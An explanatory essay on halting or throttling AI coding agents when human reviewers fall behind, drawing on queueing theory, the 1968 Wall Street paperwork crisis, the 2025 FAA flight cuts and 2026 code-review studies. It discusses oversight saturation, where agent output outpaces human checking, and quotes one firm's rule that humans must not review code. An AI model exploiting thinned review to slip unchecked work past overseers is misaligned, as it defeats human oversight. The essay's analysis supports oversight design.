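# Circuit breakers triggered by reviewer overload rather than by observed harm

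## What it means to halt a system because its reviewers are overloaded

Many automated systems produce work that a person is supposed to check before it takes effect, such as code changes or insurance decisions. A circuit breaker triggered by reviewer overload is a rule that slows or stops such a system when its reviewers fall too far behind, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Similar mechanisms already existed in electrical wiring and software. In 2026 researchers proposed this one for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

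Reviewer overload has been well measured in software development. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume while the pool of reviewers had grown to 1.5 times its size, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review bots rose from about 19% to about 84%.

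When bad code gets through, someone often has to undo it with a "revert", so reverts are a usual sign of damage. They fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, so a rule that stopped the agents when reverts rose would not have fired. The thinner human review may have done no harm because the bots caught what people used to catch, or it may have done harm that reverts do not record. The data cannot show which, because, as He and colleagues point out, reverts miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain later.

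A rule based on reverts is a harm trigger, which stops a system after an incident, an error or a loss. For example, US stock exchanges suspend trading for at least 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A capacity trigger stops or slows the system when review load passes a set limit. At the software company, it would have tracked the load on each reviewer, which had doubled.

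### The loop, with numbers

Suppose a team has four reviewers, and each can check ten code changes a day properly. The team's oversight capacity, the amount of work it can check in a given time at a stated standard of care, is 40 changes a day. Coding agents submit 30 changes a day, which is the arrival rate. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by oversight capacity, in this case 0.75. The service rate, the number of changes the reviewers actually finish each day, keeps up with the arrival rate, so little work waits.

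Then someone upgrades the agents and they submit 60 changes a day. The reviewers finish 40, so utilisation is now 1.5 and the backlog of work waiting for review grows by 20 changes a day.

Suppose the capacity trigger has a trip point of 80 waiting changes and a reset point of 20. On the fourth day the backlog reaches 80 and the agents stop. The reviewers continue at 40 changes a day and bring the backlog down to 20 in a day and a half, then the agents start again. If nothing else has changed, the backlog is back at 80 three days later. The agents therefore run for three days in every four and a half and submit 180 changes in that time, an average of 40 a day, which is the team's review capacity. The trigger holds average intake to what the team can check, without adding any review capacity. A throttle, a partial halt that lowers the arrival rate without cutting it to zero, could reach much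 the same average with less stopping and starting.

The halt has to stop the agents from producing changes as well as stop the queue from accepting them. If the agents keep writing code during the pause and the changes pile up somewhere else, reviewers will face that backlog when intake resumes.

Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory, relates backlog to delay. The average number of items in a queueing system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item spends there (L = λW). *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a student who receives 50 emails a day that need an answer and has, on average, 150 unanswered. She takes 150 / 50 = 3 days to reply on average. Once the review loop above has settled into its cycle, its backlog swings steadily between 20 and 80 and so averages 50. With 40 arrivals a day, the average change waits a day and a quarter.

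Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, proves the law from the fact that an item accumulates waiting time while it is in a queue. Suppose N items arrive over T days and wait a total of A item-days. Then A/T is the average number of items waiting, N/T is the arrival rate, and A/N is the average wait. Since A/T = (N/T) × (A/N), the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait, and a team that knows any two of these quantities can work out the third.

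It describes averages over a period already observed, so it does not forecast a queue that is still growing. It also does not measure the quality of reviews. A reviewer who approves changes without reading them shortens both the queue and the wait, so the team looks healthier on those two measures. The denominator of utilisation is therefore the highest rate the team can sustain with proper care, not the rate at which it is closing items. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the extra code shipped instead of sitting open, and the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. A trigger that counted only open pull requests might well have missed the overload.

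### From house wiring to software to people

The circuit breaker is named after a device that protects houses. Michael Nygard's *Release It!*, which popularised the idea among programmers, introduces it with the early days of domestic electricity, in a passage that O'Reilly's *Pattern5.2 Circuit Breaker* reproduces. People plugged in too many appliances, and because the heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, wires inside walls sometimes caught fire. The first remedy was the fuse, which burns out and cuts the current before the wiring can start a fire. Some householders replaced spent fuses with copper pennies, which were about the same size and did not burn out. The resettable breaker came later, and DevPath's *Circuit Breaker*, a programming course text, gives its principle as "detect excess usage, fail first, and open the circuit".

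A household circuit breaker is a capacity trigger under the definitions used here, because it responds to the load on the wire before the wire causes any damage.

A software circuit breaker usually responds to failures. It is a small component that sits between two programs when one depends on the other across a network. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud systems, defines three states. In the closed state, the breaker lets requests through and counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens, and every request fails immediately without reaching the struggling service until a timer runs out. The breaker is then half-open and lets a limited number of trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if any of them fails. The half-open state exists because a recovering service may handle a few requests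 but fail again if it receives too many at once.

Some software circuit breakers trip on load. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes a breaker for systems that queue requests, which opens when the queue fills up. Halting a system because its reviewers are overloaded is closer to that breaker, and to an electrical breaker, than to one that counts failures.

An overloaded database can refuse a request with error code 429 ("too many requests"), and in Microsoft's worked example the breaker trips on the first 429 it receives. A human reviewer may give no such signal and keep approving requests when overloaded. In the log, these hurried approvals look the same as careful ones, except perhaps for how quickly they come. Counting failed requests is therefore of little use, so the designer has to measure the reviewer's load or test the quality of review directly.

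The half-open state has the same problem. If the agents submit a trial batch of ten changes and the reviewers promptly approve all ten, that could mean the reviewers have recovered or that they have stopped reading. A better trial would include seeded errors, which are known faults placed in the review stream to see how many the reviewers catch. A timer is also a poor guide to when work should resume. The requests that an open software breaker refuses are usually lost, although Microsoft's guide allows for recording them and replaying them later. During a review halt, the reviewers are still working through everything that arrived before it. The time they need depends on the size of the backlog, so it makes more sense to base the reset point on the items or hours of work remaining than on elapsed time.

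### The proposal for AI agents

The clearest published version of the idea for AI is in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It describes "oversight saturation", a failure in which agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow. Adding agents compounds the problem. Reviewers come to trust the output too readily. Repeated requests for approval wear down their attention until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skills needed to spot a fault. According to the report, all this can be under way long before reviewers miss any particular failure.

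The first remedy Reid and colleagues propose is what they call reviewer capacity thresholds. For each level of risk, an organisation defines the maximum review load that one reviewer can sustain in a given period, and it tracks load through measures such as the age of the approval queue. When load exceeds this limit, the system "must introduce latency, pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers". Reid and colleagues class this as prevention. They class reviewers' authority to stop an agent or roll back its actions as recovery, along with other measures for dealing with a failure that has already begun.

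Pausing agents reduces reviewer utilisation by lowering the arrival rate, and adding reviewers reduces it by raising capacity. Adding latency reduces the load only if an agent must wait for a verdict on one task before starting the next. Otherwise, holding every item for an hour makes them all arrive an hour later at the same rate. The proposal is a single paragraph with no figures for the thresholds, so it is best read as a design to be tested.

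### Why stop before anything has gone wrong

The main argument for a capacity trigger is that overload can hide the errors that would set off a harm trigger. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about institutions such as patent offices and courts, makes this argument in a form that is easy to extend. Let V be the number of items that need review in a period, h the hours each one needs and C the hours reviewers have. Reviewers can check everything carefully only while V × h ≤ C. If a fraction p of the items contain an error and reviewers detect a fraction d of those errors, they catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d).

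Now suppose that overloaded reviewers still check properly whatever they get to, and approve the rest unchecked. Detection falls in proportion to the share of items they reach, which is C / (V × h). If d₀ is the detection rate of a team with enough time, the number of errors the institution sees is p × d₀ × C / h, which doesn't depend on the volume V. For example, a team with just enough time for 100 changes a week receives 100, five of them faulty, and catches four. If volume doubles the next week with the same staff, ten changes are faulty, and the team still catches four but misses six instead of one. A harm trigger that counts the errors reviewers find would register four in both weeks.

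Some of the missed errors would eventually show up as outages or complaints, which a harm trigger could detect, but they may show up late, and the worst ones are rare. If one change in 10,000 could cause a serious outage, a team that receives 60 changes a day will wait more than five months, on average, for the first one to arrive, whereas the backlog in the worked example hit its limit in four days.

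The obvious alternative to halting the system is to hire more reviewers, and sometimes that is the right answer. But if the load keeps compounding, hiring delays the overload by less than one might expect. Naito calculates that when load grows 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years.

However, a full queue is not itself a harm. Where nothing takes effect until a reviewer approves it, a waiting change cannot break anything, and the queue already holds back unreviewed changes. A capacity trigger makes such a system safer only if long queues lead reviewers to hurry or managers to send work around them. The second happened at the company in He and colleagues' study, which began passing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the study period. The case for a trigger is much stronger where work takes effect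 unless a reviewer objects in time, because the backlog then consists of live, unchecked actions.

Halting a system can also do harm. Microsoft advises against using a circuit breaker where waiting for it to reset would cause unacceptable delay, and the same applies to waiting for human reviewers. Halting an agent that repairs security flaws, for example, can leave those flaws unrepaired. If the thinner review at the software company was harmless, a halt there would have given up a large gain in output without preventing any harm.

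Some developers reject the premise that people need to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which describes AI-assisted code outpacing reviewers across many organisations, quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." On this view, if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, it hardly matters that human review has become nominal. Naito replies that the absolute number of serious failures is what matters in high-stakes fields. If volume triples while the error rate halves, failures rise by half. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the value of the extra work and the number of failures there would have been had people done that work.

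## Two halts ordered because overseers fell behind: Wall Street in 1968 and US airspace in 2025

In the second half of 1968, US stock exchanges closed on Wednesdays because brokers' clerks could not keep up with the paperwork. In November 2025, the US government cut flights at 40 airports because too few air traffic controllers were coming to work. In both cases, an authority restricted a whole industry because the people responsible for its work were overstretched. AI played no part in either halt, and the people who fell behind were not quite reviewers, since the clerks processed trades after they had happened and the controllers direct aircraft in flight.

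### Wall Street's paperwork crisis

In the 1960s a share trade was complete only when a paper certificate changed hands. The seller's broker had four business days to deliver it to the buyer's broker, and clerks in the back offices of both firms had to record the trade and track who should receive the dividends. A trade whose certificate did not arrive on time was called a "fail to deliver".

Trading outgrew this system in 1967. The New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971), a chronology the exchange wrote for a congressional hearing partly about its own role, puts that year's volume at 2.53 billion shares, a third more than in 1966. According to Time's *Wall Street* (1968), Manhattan firms increased their back-office clerks from 22,000 to 32,000 in 18 months but still complained of a lack of trained staff.

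At first the exchange had few ways to measure the problem, because its inspections had concentrated on fraud and firms' financial soundness. In early 1968 it began sending firms a questionnaire, at least quarterly, about the state of their records. In April it began collecting monthly figures for fails, which rose from $2.67 billion at the end of that month to $4.13 billion at the end of December. Aged fails, those more than 30 days old, peaked at $837 million in July.

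The exchange also came to use two warning levels. One was an arrival rate of 75,000 transactions a day on the New York and American exchanges combined. The other was a level of fails equal to 2.5 days of the two exchanges' dollar volume. By Little's law, this ratio of backlog to arrival rate gives an average delay, but only a rough one here, because most fails came from over-the-counter trading, which the exchanges' volume did not include. At the end of 1969, the readings were 59,300 transactions and 1.8 days. The chronology does not tie any automatic action to either level. A committee of industry executives watched the figures and recommended what to do.

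The exchanges restricted trading for everyone three times before 1969:

- In August 1967 the New York exchange closed 90 minutes early on nine consecutive business days.
- From January 22 to March 1, 1968, all securities markets closed at 2 p.m. instead of 3:30 p.m. Firms had to keep their offices staffed until at least 7 p.m. on weekdays.
- From June 12, 1968 until the end of the year, the markets closed one day a week.

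The New York exchange also restricted individual firms based on their questionnaire answers. It usually began by stopping a firm from opening offices or hiring more salespeople. If that was not enough, the firm had to stop advertising, trading on its own account and underwriting new share issues. In extreme cases the exchange capped the orders a firm could accept, or made it sell branches. At the height of the crisis 47 firms were under restrictions, and 105 were at one time or another. The exchange wanted to penalise only the firms that had mismanaged their growth. Fewer orders also gave a firm's clerks time to correct old errors.

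### What cleared the backlog

Trading hours fell 12% in 1968, but share volume rose 16% to a record 2.93 billion. DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation* quotes William Jaenike, who worked at the American Stock Exchange at the time, as concluding that the closures had only pushed "the volume into the remaining trading days and hours". The annual totals seem to support him, since they imply that volume per trading hour rose by about a third. But much of that rise came before the restrictions. *Time* reported in January 1968, just before the markets shortened their day, that daily volume was already 38% above the 1967 average.

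The monthly statistics in the New York Stock Exchange chronology allow a better test because they count trades as well as shares, and a clerk's workload depends more on the number of trades. The weekly and hourly figures below are calculated from those statistics.

| Period | Trading hours in a normal week | Trades a week | Trades an hour | Total fails at end | Aged fails at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
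| April–May 1968 | 27.5 | 238,000 | 8,700 | $3.47bn | $535m |
| July–December 1968 | 22 | 175,000 | 7,900 | $4.13bn | $650m |
| January–June 1969 | 20 | 160,000 | 8,000 | $2.18bn | $271m |
| July–September 1969 | 22.5 | 140,000 | 6,200 | $1.47bn | $123m |

During the Wednesday closures, trades per week fell by about a quarter and trades per hour fell slightly. If the same trades had moved to the other four days, trades per hour would have risen by a quarter. The closures therefore probably reduced the work reaching the clerks, although two months is a short baseline and some of the drop may have come from a quiet summer.

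The closures did not clear the backlog. Total fails were 19% higher at the end of December than at the end of May. Fails might have grown faster without the closures, but the exchange's figures can't show whether they would have.

The decline came in 1969, when the markets opened five days a week but for only four hours a day, slightly less trading time than under the Wednesday closures. Trades per week fell by another 9%, and total fails almost halved in six months. If the clerks had been just about keeping pace in late 1968, the drop in trades would have freed more than two weeks of their capacity over those six months. By the exchange's own measure, the whole backlog at the end of 1968 equaled at most about four days of trading. Fewer trades could therefore explain the whole decline, provided the clerks kept working at the same rate.

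By the third quarter of 1969, trades per hour were falling while the markets lengthened their hours, so demand was clearly weakening. The decline was less visible in share volume because the average trade had become larger. Between April–December 1968 and the same months of 1969, the number of shares traded fell by only 5% or 6%, while the number of trades fell by 19%.

The exchange's new clearing system, the Central Certificate Service, arrived too late to be the main cause of the drop in fails. It kept certificates in a vault and transferred ownership by computer entry. It started with four companies' shares in June 1968, but the exchange says operating problems limited its contribution until August 1969 and it played no major role until 1970. Total fails were already down to $1.40 billion by the end of August 1969.

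Some simpler rules may have done more to reduce the oldest fails. In July 1968 the exchange began matching up overdue trades so that firms could settle them without passing a certificate along a chain of brokers. From August 2 firms had to close any contract still undelivered after 50 days, a limit the exchange later cut to 30 days for shares. From December the exchange counted fails that were 40 or more days old against a firm's capital. Aged fails peaked just as the first of these rules came in, which is consistent with the rules having helped, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

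The evidence on restricting individual firms is even weaker. The exchange says these firms' capacity "improved dramatically", but it published no comparison with firms it had not restricted. Its overall explanation is lower volume and better procedures, and the monthly figures are consistent with that.

Trading slumped in early 1970, and firms that had paid for clerks and computers to handle the earlier rush could no longer cover their costs. By April, two-thirds of the exchange's members that held accounts for the public were losing money on their commission business. Over 1969 and 1970, 129 member organisations closed, merged or sold themselves to other firms. The paperwork crisis and falling share prices both contributed.

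### US airspace during the 2025 shutdown

The US government shut down on October 1, 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. Air traffic controllers had to keep working without pay, and a growing number called in sick or took time off for other jobs. Cooper and Tsui reported for CNN that nearly 80% of controllers were out at New York City area facilities on October 31 (*Worst weekend for air traffic controller staffing since start of shutdown*).

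The main public measure of the shortage was the "staffing trigger". The Washington radio station WMAL describes this as a warning from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, that a facility has fewer controllers than the planned minimum. Cooper and Tsui say it means that controllers have had to change operations, for example by rerouting or delaying flights, to stay safe with fewer people. Such adjustments are routine. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, note that when the FAA is short of controllers, it limits the number of flights in the air to what the available controllers can handle safely.

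Triggers became more common during the shutdown. CNN counted 98 over the weekend of October 31 and 393 since the shutdown began, about four times as many as on the same dates a year earlier. Delays also rose. Airlines for America's *New Data Shows Huge Impact of the Government Shutdown on Airlines* (2025), an analysis of FAA data, found that staffing problems contributed to 5% of delay minutes in the first nine months of 2025, 16% in October and 47% in the first six days of November.

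On November 7 the FAA limited traffic nationally. Its *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required each airline to cut its scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 busy airports. The cut was to start at 4% and rise to 6% on November 11, 8% on November 13 and 10% on November 14. International flights were exempt. The order also moved commercial space launches to the night and let understaffed facilities drop optional services, such as help for parachute flights. A large airline faced a fine of up to $75,000 for each flight over its limit.

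On November 12, the day the shutdown ended, the FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) froze the cut at 6%, the highest it ever reached. The same document barred most private and charter flights from 12 of the airports. An *Addendum to November 12, 2025, Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order* (2025) lowered the cut to 3% from November 15, and the FAA ended all the restrictions at 6 a.m. on November 17.

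The count of triggers peaked at 81 on November 8. For later days the official figures disagree with one another:

| Date | Required cut | Triggers, as first published | Triggers, as later revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 8 | 4% | 81 | |
| November 11 | 6% | 11 | |
| November 12 | 6% | 4 | 13 |
| November 13 | 6% | 4 | |
| November 14 | 6% | 3 | 6 |
| November 15 | 3% | 8 | |
| November 16 | 3% | 1 | |

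The 4 for November 12 comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement that day, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Freeze* (2025). Two days later, an FAA release (2025) gave 13 for the same date and 3 for November 14, and the FAA's statement ending the order (2025) raised that 3 to 6. Officials probably published counts before the day was over. If so, the count of one trigger for November 16, which the FAA cited when it lifted the order that day, may also have been too low. None of the revised counts comes near 81, so the recovery was real.

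Press reports used different units, so they are hard to compare with the official series. Travel Weekly's *FAA lifts emergency flight reduction order* describes the last three counts as airport delays, although a trigger does not always cause a delay. AP's *By the Numbers* (2025) counts facilities where the FAA warned of possible staffing problems, and reports an average of 30 on shutdown weekends.

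### How many cancellations the order caused

Nobody has published a full count of the flights cancelled because of the 2025 order. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) shows that the larger US airlines cancelled 14,195 of 570,550 scheduled domestic flights in November 2025, or 2.49%. A year earlier the rate was 0.5% (*Air Travel Consumer Report*, 2025). At that rate, airlines would have cancelled about 2,900 flights in November 2025, so they cancelled about 11,300 more than usual. But the statistics do not separate cancellations by cause, and the excess also includes flights lost to controller shortages and bad weather.

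The best breakdown of cancellations by cause covers only November 7–9. Airlines for America, the trade group for the largest carriers, attributed 3,756 of its members' cancellations on those days to staffing, and 60% of those, or about 2,250, to the order. The shortage would have grounded the other 1,500 anyway. The 60% figure is not a reliable guide to the whole month, because the required cut and the shortage moved in opposite directions after November 10.

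Cancellations exceeded the required percentage from November 8 to 10, peaking at more than 10% of flights when the order required 4%, according to Travel Weekly. On November 16 airlines cancelled 0.25%, although the order still required 3%. The FAA had said on November 14 that some carriers' reductions were deficient, and two days later it was "reviewing and assessing enforcement options".

The disruption also affected bookings for travel after the order ended. Travel Weekly's *The government shutdown put a damper on Thanksgiving air travel* reported that, in a sample of 21 airports, Thanksgiving bookings were 1.6% above the previous year's on October 31 and 3.3% below on November 14. Bookings fell most steeply in the week after the cuts began, but controller absences also peaked that week.

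### The safety data and the charge of politics

When the FAA (2025) announced the cuts, it said it had reviewed confidential safety reports from pilots and controllers, and that the data showed "increased stress on the system". The order repeated this without a number. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy cited aircraft flying too close together, more runway incidents and pilots' concerns about controllers' responses, but did not release the underlying data, as CBS News noted in *FAA lifts emergency order that slashed flights at 40 major U.S. airports*. In its *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025), the FAA added that the data had shown a correlation between staffing and stress, but did not say how strong it was or how the agency had measured stress.

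The FAA's order was not triggered by limited capacity alone, because the agency cited near misses as well as missing staff. A runway incident is a warning of harm even when nobody is hurt. The decisions to ease and lift the order relied much more openly on staffing.

Some airline chiefs pressed officials to justify the cuts, according to AviationPros' *Some Airline CEOs Pushed Trump Officials to Justify Flight Cuts*. Critics also suspected that the administration wanted to push Democrats into a deal to end the shutdown. In a letter on November 14, 26 House Democrats asked for the data, Bloomberg Government's *House Democrats Seek Data Behind FAA’s Shutdown Flight Cuts* (2025) reported. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats complained in the letter that the administration had not properly coordinated with the aviation industry. A week later their leader, Larsen (2025),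 said that the data had still not arrived and questioned whether the motive was safety or politics. At a hearing covered by Fortune (2025), Senator Tammy Duckworth also accused the administration of playing politics. Duffy maintained throughout that the decision rested on data and that the FAA's safety experts had recommended it.

There is little doubt that the shortage was real. CNN and AP independently found it in the FAA's daily operations plans, and it shows up in the delay figures from before the order. But the FAA published nothing that would let an outsider judge whether the shortage warranted a national cut of 4% or 10%. The timing of the order's end doesn't settle the argument either, because the deal in Congress both promised controllers their pay and ended the political dispute. The FAA would have had reason to lift the cuts then under either explanation.

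### Measuring, grading and lifting a halt

Staffing triggers and fails to deliver have different weaknesses as measures of overload, and neither measures how carefully people were working. If a trigger means that a facility is below its planned minimum, it records a loss of capacity but not the load on the remaining controllers. Cutting flights reduces that load but doesn't bring back absent staff, so the trigger count can't show whether the cut is working. Fails do respond to a halt, but the exchange counted them in dollars, so when share prices fell, as they did in 1969, the same undelivered certificates counted as a smaller backlog.

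The exchange could grade its limits firm by firm because it knew from the questionnaires which firms were in trouble. The FAA set one percentage for all 40 airports, whatever the staffing at each, and relied on its local controls to deal with the differences. It also fixed the steps in advance, which gave airlines time to rebook passengers but tied the size of the cut to the date. The required cut rose from 4% on November 8, when there were 81 triggers, to 6% on November 11, when there were 11. A rule based on the load would have reduced the cut over those days, but with less notice for passengers. The replacement order moved partly towards such a rule. It let the FAA change the percentage with a notice on its website, and shortened the notice that airlines had to give of their cuts from seven days to four.

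Neither authority had published a specific threshold for lifting its halt. The FAA said in its order only that restrictions would end once funding returned and the agency was confident that stress had "adequately decreased". This left room for judgement, but airlines could not tell how close the restrictions were to ending, and by the last weekend many seem to have stopped waiting for them to end.

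The exchange first tried returning to full hours in one step, on March 4, 1968, before it had any monthly figures for fails, but a little over three months later it was closing on Wednesdays. In 1969 it restored hours more gradually, adding half an hour to the four-hour day on July 7 and another half hour on September 29. Trades rose by more than 40% in October and total fails rose from $1.47 billion to $1.87 billion, although aged fails continued to decline. The exchange waited until May 4, 1970 to restore the last half hour, and by then aged fails were about a fifteenth of their peak.

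## Checking that overload makes review worse

A capacity trigger halts work that has not yet harmed anyone. That is reasonable only if overloaded reviewers miss more faults than reviewers with enough time. A long queue does not prove this, because reviewers may fall behind while still checking carefully.

Delay and detection therefore need separate evidence. Delay is the time a change waits for a reviewer plus the time the review takes. Detection is the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch (d in the earlier example). The large software studies of 2026 measured delay well and reviewers' comments fairly well, but none measured detection.

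### Slower review

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at Meta each submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and that the changes were about twice as long. Together these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. This is good evidence that reviewers fell behind, but it covers only delay, not the quality of their reviews.

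Meta responded by letting software approve some low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues report that these changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that developers reverted them a third as often. The system selects these changes using a model that scores each change for risk, and for code written by people the default setting admits only the safest 5%. Selection like this can produce a large gap by itself, so the comparison doesn't show that human review adds little. The paper illustrates the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the unflagged changes would cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, regardless of who reviewed them.

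Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so the two economists could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but finished tasks rose by at most 12%, if at all. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

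A November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a blog post, gives its main estimates:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts AI agents |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Duration of the review itself | +58.5% |
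| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Two days earlier, Woodruff had published an essay arguing that most teams under this pressure end up rubber-stamping. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper, and now thinks the typical firm responds by "reading harder". The comments only partly support him. Reviewers may have read more closely, or they may have read as before and found more to complain about because the code was worse. Woodruff notes that the incoming code does get worse in the economists' model. The longer reviews are also ambiguous, since a reviewer handling several changes at once will take longer over each without giving any of them more attention.

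The figure most relevant to a capacity trigger is review labour, which grew slightly faster than pull requests, so each change got about 6% more of it. These firms had longer queues, but on average they did not ration reviewers' time. The study is therefore good evidence that review can hold up when a firm moves people into it, but a poor guide to firms that don't. Woodruff adds that firms which pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on incidents.

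### Thinner review

The result was different at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, so reviewers approved nearly all the extra pull requests without comment. This is what we would expect if reviewers have a fixed amount of careful attention and approve whatever exceeds it without close review.

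This company recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful review, so its overall delay was a misleading measure. During 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to 66 hours or more for the slowest tenth of pull requests, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that a person had commented on, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

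He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review, so reviewers were not simply trusting the AI's code. Review became thinner across the company's work in general, which fits an explanation based on reviewers' workload.

Still, an approval without comment can follow a good review. Bots also reviewed most of the company's pull requests by then, and a person who agrees with the bot may have nothing to add.

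Thinner review is harder to find in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same rate as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

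Reviewers' own accounts are gloomier. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 practitioners reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* went further and asked about the quality of the reviews. Its researchers, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. They put each question about changes since AI-assisted coding to only about 240 to 320 people:

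- 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said less often.
- 42% felt pressure to review faster more often, and 13% less often.
- 56% agreed that review drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed.

One interviewee described an AI-written fix that fixed the problem it was meant to solve but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the change.

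The same survey provides little evidence that AI review reduces the load. About 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and they were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume than those who hadn't, probably because people turn to AI when they are already behind. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. Both results can be true, because a tool can improve each review while the number of reviews keeps growing. But these answers are opinions, and tired reviewers are poorly placed to know what they have missed. Also, only 9% of the invited developers responded.

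Interviews with 17 experienced developers suggest how a hurried review goes wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight of their agents. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which saves a lot of time but misses errors that the tests don't catch.

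### What reverts can show

The share of reverts fell slightly at the company He and colleagues studied, which is evidence against a collapse in quality. If reviewers had approved a lot of badly broken code, developers would have had to revert much of it. Authors also didn't follow their AI-written pull requests with an unusual number of bug fixes over the next two weeks.

But reverts are a poor measure of detection, because they depend on other things as well. Keep p for the share of incoming changes that are faulty and d for detection, and let s be the share of missed faults that someone later undoes with a revert. Then

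reverts per change = p × (1 − d) × s.

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch 80% of them, and developers revert half of what gets through. Reverts are then 0.5% of changes. If reviewers catch only 60%, reverts double to 1%. But if better AI tools also halve the share of faulty changes to 2.5%, reverts stay at 0.5% even though reviewers have become much less reliable. The revert rate would rise only when the share of faulty changes rose again, and by then the harm would have happened.

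A fall in s would also hide the problem, because developers often repair a fault with a new change rather than undo the old one. At this company, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold, but bug fixes grew 2.6-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. Rapid growth also lowers the measured revert rate, by about 9% if volume grows 10% a month and reverts come a month after the changes they undo.

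The study also counted pull requests that were reverts, but did not trace each one to the change it undid. It therefore cannot compare changes that people read closely with changes they approved without comment, and a capacity trigger depends on that comparison.

### Patent examiners and radiologists

Better evidence on detection comes from the US patent office, which gives its examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts the allowance each time it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, the same examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Comparing each examiner before and after promotion rules out the possibility that the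 hurried ones were just more lenient people. Promotion also changes other things, such as how much supervision examiners get, so the shorter time may not explain the whole effect.

In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 readings at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at double speed. At those rates, a radiologist who read twice as many scans in an hour would make more than five times as many major misses. The experiment was tiny, and one of the five radiologists did no worse at double speed.

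Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, had far more data, from 2.9 million examinations, but could not control the workload. They found that major errors were associated with longer and busier shifts. Fatigue and volume tend to rise together over a shift, so their contributions are hard to separate.

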